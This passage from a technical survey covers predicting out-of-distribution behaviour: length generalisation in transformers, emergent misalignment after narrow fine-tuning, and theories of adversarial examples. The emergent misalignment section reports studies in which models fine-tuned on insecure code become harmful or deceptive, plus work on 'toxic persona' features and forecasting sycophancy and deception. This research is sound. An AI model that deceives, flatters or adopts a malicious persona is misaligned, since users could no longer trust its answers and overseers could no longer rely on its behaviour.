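$L$ and $L'$ are the two losses, $E$ and $E'$ are the parts of them that no model can remove, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the training data largely determine this curve, while model size, optimiser settings and even the choice between quite different architectures matter little. A loss-to-loss curve can therefore extend a scaling law's prediction to text unlike the training text, once someone has measured the losses on both collections for several models trained on the same data. These measurements are easier for text than for images, because each next word serves as its own label. The curve has to be fitted again when the training data change, and a loss still has to be converted into an error rate.

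Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers are correct from the model's internal state. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. A correct procedure compares the price with each bound, so they first located where Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents the results of these comparisons. For a new question, they copied that part of the model's internal state into its runs on other questions that it had answered correctly. If the answers to those other questions changed as the procedure requires, they took this as evidence that the model was still following the procedure on the new question and had answered it correctly.

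Each method is measured by the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After the currency format was changed, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The internal method scored 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence in its first words. It was the best method for eight of ten such changes across five tasks. Its advantage was small on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. When distracting text was added to those questions, it scored 0.810, compared with 0.770.

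The method requires a known procedure for the task and a shift that leaves the task unchanged, such as a new currency or wording. These conditions are strong, but an engineer can sometimes verify them before deployment. The score ranks answers by trustworthiness but does not by itself give the share that will be wrong.

### Predictions without data from the new setting

Two attempts from 2026 use no inputs from the new setting, so their scores rank any two networks in the same order whatever shift comes next. That order cannot always be right, because either classifier in the task of Tsipras and colleagues can be the better one, depending on which correlation disappears. Such scores must therefore rely on an assumption about the kinds of shift that will occur.

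*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for recognising each class. The method extracts each class's circuit separately in several known domains, such as photographs and paintings, and measures the similarity of each pair of circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. It is high if the network uses similar circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and in paintings, but a different circuit to recognise horses.

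Across 48 combinations of architecture, training method and regularisation on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the domain left out of training. The correlation was 0.73 for held-out accuracy on the known domains, 0.72 for the agreement method and 0.58 for the confidence threshold. But the ranking of methods depends on the networks. Yu and colleagues tested other networks on the same images, and the agreement method reached 0.909 and the confidence threshold 0.708.

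Banerjee and colleagues prove that ranking two networks by their score gives the wrong order with probability at most $\sigma^2/(Mm^2)$, where $M$ is the number of sampled domains, $m$ is the true difference between the networks' average scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across domains. If $\sigma$ equals $m$, sampling three domains limits this probability to one third. In their experiments, the correlation between score and accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 when only one domain was used. The theorem requires the known domains to be a random sample of those the network will be used on. An engineer would mostly want to know whether the scores rank networks by accuracy, which requires the further assumption that a more accurate network always has the higher average score. Banerjee and colleagues checked this assumption on three datasets but did not prove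 it.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, need only the network's outputs. For chest X-rays, they compare the outputs for two successive images of the same patient with those for images of two different patients:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference, same patient}}{\text{average squared difference, different patients}}$$

With average differences of 0.02 and 0.08, the score is 0.75. A high score means that the outputs depend more on the patient than on incidental differences between images. For 44 networks, the score's rank correlation with diagnostic performance was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three external collections of X-rays. On a fourth, which contains only pneumonia cases and controls, the correlation was 0.31, but it rose to 0.66 when the score used only the pneumonia output.

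Their error bound assumes that the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same and that the distance between the old and new distributions is limited. It also assumes that outputs change smoothly with the image and that error rises with the variation of outputs within a class. An engineer with no data from the new hospital cannot check the first two assumptions.

On the probit scale, performance on the three collections had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.83 with ordinary held-out performance on the original X-rays and 0.71 to 0.76 with the new score, though the differences were not statistically significant. The new score helped to predict which networks would lie above or below the line, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. Mahbub and Biswas found that, across 27 ImageNet networks, a version of the score was still correlated with accuracy on five shifted datasets after they controlled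 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

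## Two test cases from language models: longer inputs and narrow fine-tuning

For tasks with exact rules, such as sorting a list, theorists can often tell from the definition of the task whether a network trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. But no theory predicted that training a language model to write insecure code could also make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

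### Longer inputs

Most language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers and then predict the next token. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The same weights can in principle process a sequence of any length, so a transformer might learn a rule from short sequences and apply it correctly to longer ones, which is called length generalisation. The shift to longer inputs is unusually convenient to study because researchers know in advance how the new inputs will differ and can compute the correct answers.

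In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on several small tasks. Networks trained to copy lists of up to 40 tokens, with no token repeated, copied lists of 50 perfectly. They failed on longer lists that contained only two different tokens in random order. The networks did no better than chance at addition or parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones) when inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

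Repeated tokens make a list hard to copy. If every token is unique, the network can search the original list for the token it has just written and write the one that follows, however long the list is. In a list of a's and b's, the last token written occurs in many places, so the network has to keep track of its exact position instead.

To make "simple method" precise, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. They restricted it to a version called RASP-L, in which each line takes up at most one layer of a transformer. It has no loops, because the number of layers is fixed. A program can compare two positions or move from one to the next, but it cannot do other arithmetic with them, such as finding the middle of the input by halving its length. The conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs under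 three conditions:

1. A single transformer can perform the task correctly at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program describes how to do it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Variety in the length of training sequences matters when networks learn to count from one number to another. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens counted almost perfectly at length 100, but networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

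The conjecture also suggested how to repair the failures. Zhou and colleagues labelled the positions in the input and let the network write down the running parity after each 1, so that each step depended only on the previous result. Most networks then solved 50-bit parity perfectly once the training strings were longer than 35 bits. For addition of random numbers, labels alone let networks generalise to longer inputs. When a carry had to pass through more digits than in training, networks failed if they wrote the first digit of the answer first. They still succeeded if they wrote the last digit first, as people do on paper. Training on carries of many different lengths made the first-digit order work too. These repairs are stronger evidence than the original results because they tested the conjecture's predictions about the effect of a change. However, Zhou and colleagues counted a task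 as hard if they could not find a simple program for it, though one may exist.

### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, closed this gap with C-RASP (short for Counting RASP), a language in which they could prove that some tasks have no program. A C-RASP program calculates a truth value or a whole number at every position of the input. It can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, and add, subtract and compare the counts. It can use only two kinds of information about position: repeating patterns, such as odd and even, and fixed nearby positions, such as the one immediately before.

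The following program determines whether a string of bits $x$ contains at least as many ones as zeros:

$$C_1(i)=\#\{j\le i:x_j=1\},\qquad C_0(i)=\#\{j\le i:x_j=0\},\qquad P(i)=[\,C_0(i)\le C_1(i)\,]$$

The value of $P$ at the last position is the correct answer for any length. A program for parity could check whether the number of ones equals 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 49. It would work for strings of up to 50 bits but give the wrong answer for a string of 51 ones. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity at every length.

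Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers transformers that accept up to $n$ tokens and give the correct output on every input of length up to $n/2$. Among these, it picks one that comes close to minimising a complexity penalty on the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then for every $n$ above some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of length up to $n$.

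The proof works because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms the learner can choose. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length, and training inputs of that length rule it out. Once the training inputs reach length $N_0$, the identifiability argument no longer applies, because no remaining algorithm fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

Huang and colleagues also show why copying with repetition is hard. Suppose an input of $2N$ tokens is cut in half. A transformer covered by the theorem can pass at most $C\log N$ bits of information from the first half to the second, where $C$ does not depend on $N$. Checking whether the second half repeats a first half of random a's and b's takes $N$ bits. $C$ would have to be about 100 for $N=1{,}000$ and about 50,000 for $N=1{,}000{,}000$, so no constant is large enough for every length. Addition is at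 least as hard, because adding zero to a number means copying it.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of eight algorithmic tasks, the networks generalised on exactly those that have a C-RASP program. The same was true of 17 artificial languages, 13 of which have one. One of the other four consists of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is a b. A person could easily recognise these strings, and standard measures of a language's complexity do not explain why the task is hard for transformers.

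This is impressive for a theory with no constants fitted to the results, but the experiments favoured it. Huang and colleagues chose the size of each network by its accuracy on inputs of 51 to 100 tokens, and mostly averaged only over runs that had learned the training lengths perfectly. They also took most of the tasks from earlier studies, so some of the outcomes were already known. The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer generalising on a task that has no C-RASP program. By the four tests for a predictive theory, the main shortcoming is that C-RASP predicts whether a transformer will succeed or fail, but not how accurate it will be.

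The failures are specific to transformers. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, do well on all 17 languages. Wei (2026) reports in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that a network which applies one local rule at every position learned to add 16-digit numbers and then added million-digit numbers without error. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but it fits the view that an architecture's inductive bias determines how a network extrapolates.

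### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that $N_0$ exists but does not give its value, so an engineer can't tell whether training on 50 tokens is enough. Scaling laws do not help either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that they may predict a model's loss, but that larger models and more examples often make no difference to length generalisation.

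*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive known account of length generalisation. However, no algorithm can compute a training length that is sufficient for generalising to longer inputs for all C-RASP programs. An algorithm can compute a sufficient length for a restricted version corresponding to finite-precision transformers, but that length may be exponentially large. The paper obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings after compression, so a long run of repeated symbols counts as short.

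*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers that store numbers with fixed precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of every length. The proof treats the comparison of the two as a machine with finitely many states, one of which stands for disagreement. If any input leads to that state, a fairly short one does too. By contrast, the sine function and its Taylor polynomial almost agree on the training range but diverge beyond it. However, the guarantee requires agreement on every input up to the stated length, and there are more than two quadrillion strings of up to 50 bits, so the paper also derives bounds for learning from a sample.

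Several assumptions keep these results from covering ordinary language. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the C-RASP guarantees describe an idealised series of transformers trained on ever longer inputs, whereas engineers train one network by gradient descent on a sample. Huang and colleagues cover only networks that learn a separate code for each position or use no position codes, and leave other schemes open. Above all, the theorist needs an exact rule for the correct output, which exists for sorting but not for summarising a report or giving medical advice.

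### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models on insecure code can make them behave in harmful or deceptive ways in areas unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it using incorrect advice, reinforcement learning or even data that looked harmless.

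*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the effect as an increase in misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the content of the answers lie outside the subject of the training examples. The increase must reflect a real change in behaviour, because a model that has only become less capable also gives bad answers.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can have a large effect on its answers about others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three misaligned models, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its subject eight times, and the share of misaligned answers was 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively. The study also measured how likely each model was to give certain fixed answers. On nine of ten validation pairs, each model had shifted towards the misaligned answer,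 even though the medical model had written all of these answers. This suggests that different kinds of narrow training cause a similar change.

However, many models barely show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and its severity correlated with model size at 0.67. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of task performance. Since the rate of misalignment depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares eight models and thirteen datasets under a single procedure.

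Experiments also need a control, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They measured how often the model gave unsafe responses to prompts designed to provoke them. The rate was 40.75% before fine-tuning, 45.4% after training on insecure code and 47.85% after training on secure code. The security flaws therefore cannot explain the increase in this experiment.

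### The persona explanation

A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged and a model that is malicious in general can fit a set of insecure programs equally well. By the identifiability argument, the fine-tuning examples alone cannot determine which model results. The leading explanation is that the outcome depends on the model's earlier training. The model has learned from large amounts of text to represent many kinds of character, and fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious one because that is an easy way to fit the examples.

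Evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for features that steer OpenAI's GPT-4o towards misalignment when researchers strengthen them. The most effective one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

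Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the analysis to four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening single features in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

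*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but was much better aligned in general, and found no strong example. It also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The starting model therefore seems to determine part of the outcome.

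The steering experiments show that these features can cause misaligned behaviour, rather than just correlate with it. But this evidence explains misalignment only after someone has observed it. Predicting it would require knowing which datasets strengthen such a feature in which models, and by how much.

### Forecasts from the fine-tuning data

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. By measuring how far the activity moves along such a direction, researchers can monitor the model or predict changes in its character.

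Wang and colleagues' method simulates the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. They run the original model on the $n$ training examples, record the internal state $h_i$ at the last token of each, and add the average to the internal state $a$ that the model produces on a test question:

$$\tilde a=a+\alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of the simulated effect. The test data was designed to give a model a hidden preference, and filtered so that neither people nor language models could see any connection with that preference. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the item as its favourite.

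| Item | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK are good. For Reagan, the method predicts the right direction but misses most of the increase, and for New York it predicts a rise where the preference almost disappeared. The average error is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for predicting no change. On four datasets used to test safety, including the secure and insecure code, the average error is 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. Wang and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by taking the best result from a range of values, whereas a forecaster would have to fix it in advance. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but on these figures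 it does not reliably predict how much a model will change.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask the easier question of whether fine-tuning will noticeably increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The answer counts as yes if the model chooses the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions significantly more often than before, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

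Their forecaster uses four quantities:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier experiments
- how strongly the dataset encourages it, as judged by a language model that reads the examples
- how strongly the dataset encourages any kind of misbehaviour
- how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning

A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, combines these into a forecast. Chen and colleagues fitted it on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets not used in the fitting. The regression had a 0.801 probability of ranking a case in which misbehaviour increased above one in which it did not, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best of 17 leading language models scored 0.653 when prompted for a forecast directly, and models prompted to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

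The forecaster's probabilities were also more accurate than a constant forecast. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, and always forecasting 22% would give a mean squared error of about 0.17, compared with the forecaster's 0.134. In the formula, the dataset's general push towards misbehaviour matters far more than its push towards the particular kind being forecast, which fits the persona explanation.

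This forecast comes closer to passing the four tests than any other forecast of emergent misalignment described here, because it gives a probability before training and works on new models and data. But it does not predict how often the model will misbehave, and multiple-choice questions are only a substitute for real conversations. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the fine-tuned models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. Their fine-tuning datasets all had about 1,000 examples, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

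### Exact and inexact tasks

For parity or sorting, a theorist can define the correct answer at every length, describe the possible algorithms in one language and prove which tasks those algorithms can solve. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture also offers program length as a reason why a transformer would learn one algorithm rather than another. The networks in these experiments start from random weights, so earlier training cannot influence which algorithm they learn.

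None of this is available for emergent misalignment. Researchers have no formula for a misaligned answer, so they rely on judges or multiple-choice questions, which can give different results. They also have no list of the ways a model could generalise from insecure code to other subjects, and no measure of how simple each would be for a particular model. If the persona explanation is right, that measure depends on which characters the model learned from its original training text and how easily fine-tuning can strengthen them. Vetter and colleagues' search for the source documents is a step towards such a measure, but it started from features they had found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

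## Competing explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers can define adversarial examples exactly and have been producing them for more than a decade, but still disagree about why networks are so vulnerable to them. The main explanations are the near-linearity of networks, faint but useful patterns in the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the way networks store features, and the shape of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class.

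### Perturbations that transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+r)=l\ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. This worked for every image on every network they studied, and the changes were hardly visible. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST digits, these perturbations reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though it makes them almost unreadable.

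Many perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were designed for, an effect called transfer. The table shows the share of perturbed digits that each of three classifiers misclassified. One is linear, and the others have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units.

| Source of the perturbation | Size | Linear classifier | 100-unit network | 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
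| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Perturbations designed for one network fooled the other in 6.6% or 20.3% of cases, depending on the direction, while stronger random noise fooled neither. Szegedy and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST data, so the peculiarities of a single training run or training set cannot fully explain transfer.

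Transfer lets an attacker fool a network without knowing its weights, by training a substitute and crafting perturbations against it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the successful perturbations of an input span about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions they span, the more likely it is that those of two networks overlap. The paper also found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together in every kind of direction, including harmless ones, and it constructed cases in which transfer does not occur. Perturbations will transfer between two networks that are vulnerable in similar directions, but *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that they can also transfer between networks whose vulnerable directions differ. A good explanation should therefore account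 for why transfer succeeds and why it fails.

### Linearity

Suppose a classifier computes a score $w^\top x=\sum_i w_ix_i$, and an attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. The score then changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and no term in this sum can exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The attacker reaches this limit in every term at once by choosing $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, so the largest possible change is

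$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|$$

Input changes with random signs would mostly cancel, as with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, and would typically change the weighted sum by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When all weights have the same size, deliberately chosen signs change the sum by $\sqrt n$ times as much. This factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 388 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

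*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If so, an attacker needs only the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the input, and a single step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

A network built from maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The experiments of Szegedy and colleagues also fit the explanation, since their linear classifier was about as easy to fool as their networks with hidden layers.

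The combined effect of many small pixel changes cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose we replace each pixel in an image with a block of four identical copies, each with the original weight. The attacker can then change the score by four times as much, but the score itself is also four times larger, so the classifier is no easier to fool. The attack works only if the weights let the perturbation change the score more than ordinary variation among images does. Tanay and Griffin therefore argued in 2016 that the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data along directions in which natural images hardly vary.

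Linearity itself can be tested because a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. If networks were linear around each input, an image and its perturbed version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated the exact regions along the line between the two images and found that the images lie in different regions. The line also crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

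That conclusion is right for exact linearity, but counting boundaries does not show how much the slope changes at each one. A curve made of many short segments can be almost straight. Attacks that take many small steps and recalculate the gradient at each one work better than a single large step. This is stronger evidence against linearity, because it means the slope must change enough to affect the attack. Linearity also explains transfer only if separately trained networks learn similar weights, and the most obvious reason they would is that they learn from similar data.

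### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

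$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature, such as the average of those weak features, correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will use non-robust ones whenever they help.

This explanation makes a surprising prediction. If perturbations contain useful features, a network should be able to learn to classify normal images from the perturbations alone. If they merely exploit quirks of one network, it should learn nothing of value. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

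1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target class such as cat, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

The new network classified normal images well, even though its training set would look almost completely mislabelled to a person. Its accuracy was 88% in the version with random target classes that Goh (2019) examined in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

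In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the data. They started from unrelated images and changed each one until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as a chosen training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced networks that were accurate and fairly robust. When a network without adversarial training guided the changes, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the network that guided the changes, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights.

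Goh objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He showed that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points, which leaves at most 64.5 for non-robust features. The fixed rule for choosing target classes avoids this problem. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people see will classify normal images of dogs as cats, so robust features lower its accuracy.

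Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on images that were all mislabelled but not perturbed, and it still generalised to the normal test set. He regards the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another network's errors. Such errors contain information. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat because of its pointed ears, a second network trained on the wrong label still learns to associate pointed ears with cats. Wallace's result weakens the claim that their experiment reveals something special about perturbations, but the information could still consist of useful features, as Ilyas and colleagues believe.

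Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some perturbations fool a network without containing non-robust features, so a new network cannot learn to classify normal images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. They also concede that their definition of useful non-robust features is too broad, since it would include the sum of a robust feature, such as a tail, and an easily altered pattern that predicts nothing. They argue that their experiments did not rely on such patterns, because a network could not have learned to generalise from them.

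The theory's main advantage over linearity is its explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features should fool both. However, people may be able to perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most images, they chose correctly more often than expected by chance.

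### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of theorists argues that almost any classifier with enough inputs must be vulnerable, whatever features it uses. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to every large set. For a distribution $\mu$, let $A_\varepsilon$ be the set of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a set $A$. The concentration function is

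$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon):\ \mu(A)\ge\tfrac12\,\}$$

When $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is small, nearly every point is within $\varepsilon$ of every set that contains at least half the probability.

For example, take images in which every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Half of them have an average brightness below 0.5. With 3,072 values, the average has a standard deviation of 0.0052, so 99.9% of images have an average below 0.516. Darkening each pixel by 0.016, or about 4 of the usual 255 brightness levels, is therefore enough to put almost every image in the darker half. With 150,528 values, a change of about 0.6 levels is enough.

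Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose the classifier assigns class $i$ to less than half of the space of possible images, and let $U_i$ be the highest probability density of that class. An image from the class is then already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1-U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

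If the images are spread evenly, $U_i=1$, and the probability for $\varepsilon=1$ is at least 99.3% for any number of pixels. A perturbation of length 1 becomes less visible the more pixels it is spread over.

Photographs, however, are not spread evenly over the space of possible images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how small a region each class occupies by fitting the tightest box they could around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at $32\times32$ pixels to 2.91 at $96\times96$. They found the same trend for photographs of food and computer-generated images.

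The density of a class in such a box must reach at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere, which makes the theorem's bound useless for small perturbations. With $\lambda=0.80$, the bound is informative only once the typical change per pixel value reaches about 0.5, half the full brightness range. Typical changes of only about 0.001 to 0.01 were enough to fool the networks in the study. The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough, because the researchers had to create most of the images by altering a few hundred originals per class, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the bound to be informative about changes this small. Pal and colleagues have also proved that a robust classifier can exist if classes are concentrated in small regions that are far enough apart.

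Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested whether more pixels make networks easier to fool. They reduced the same photographs to four resolutions, from $64\times64$ to $400\times400$, and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. Some had defences such as adversarial training. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This threshold generally fell as resolution increased. It fell by a factor of about 30 for an adversarially trained EfficientNet on vegetable seeds, and by a factor of 10 for a classifier based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Forcing a particular wrong answer was only slightly harder than causing any error, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions.

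If a perturbation of the same total length always sufficed, as the theorem suggests for evenly spread data, the threshold should have fallen by a factor of 39, the same factor by which the number of pixel values grew. The EfficientNet result is close to this, unlike the CLIP result. CLIP is also puzzling because it resizes every image to $224\times224$ pixels, so the network processes the same number of inputs at every resolution. The trend is therefore better established than its cause, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

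### Random convolutional networks

Other theorems avoid assumptions about the data by considering networks with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. They prove that for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 95%. If most of the $N$ input values are not close to zero, the step's length relative to the input is of order $1/\sqrt N$. No method could find much smaller perturbations in general, because even a random linear classifier requires one of about that size.

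The argument in simplified form uses three facts about a large random network. Its output at the input is at most some constant $a$ in size. The gradient there has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. An attacker who follows the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a$$

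This is enough to change its sign. The third fact means the network is nearly linear around the input, so the theorem supports the linear explanation for random networks, even though trained networks are not exactly linear.

In an earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) reached a similar result using concentration of measure. Rotating the input of a random first layer has the same effect, on average, as drawing new weights. For suitable networks, half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, so a small rotation is nearly always enough to change the output's sign. The proof shows that a perturbation exists but doesn't give a method for finding it.

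The 2026 theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes ordinary ReLUs. It also limits how much wider each layer may be than the one before, and many image networks expand three colour channels to dozens in their first layer. The main limitation is that the theorem assumes random weights, whereas training makes the weights depend on the data. Other theorists have proved that adversarial examples exist for some trained networks with two layers, but the theorems on random networks show only that ordinary architectures are fragile before training, not how much training reduces or increases that fragility.

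### Superposition

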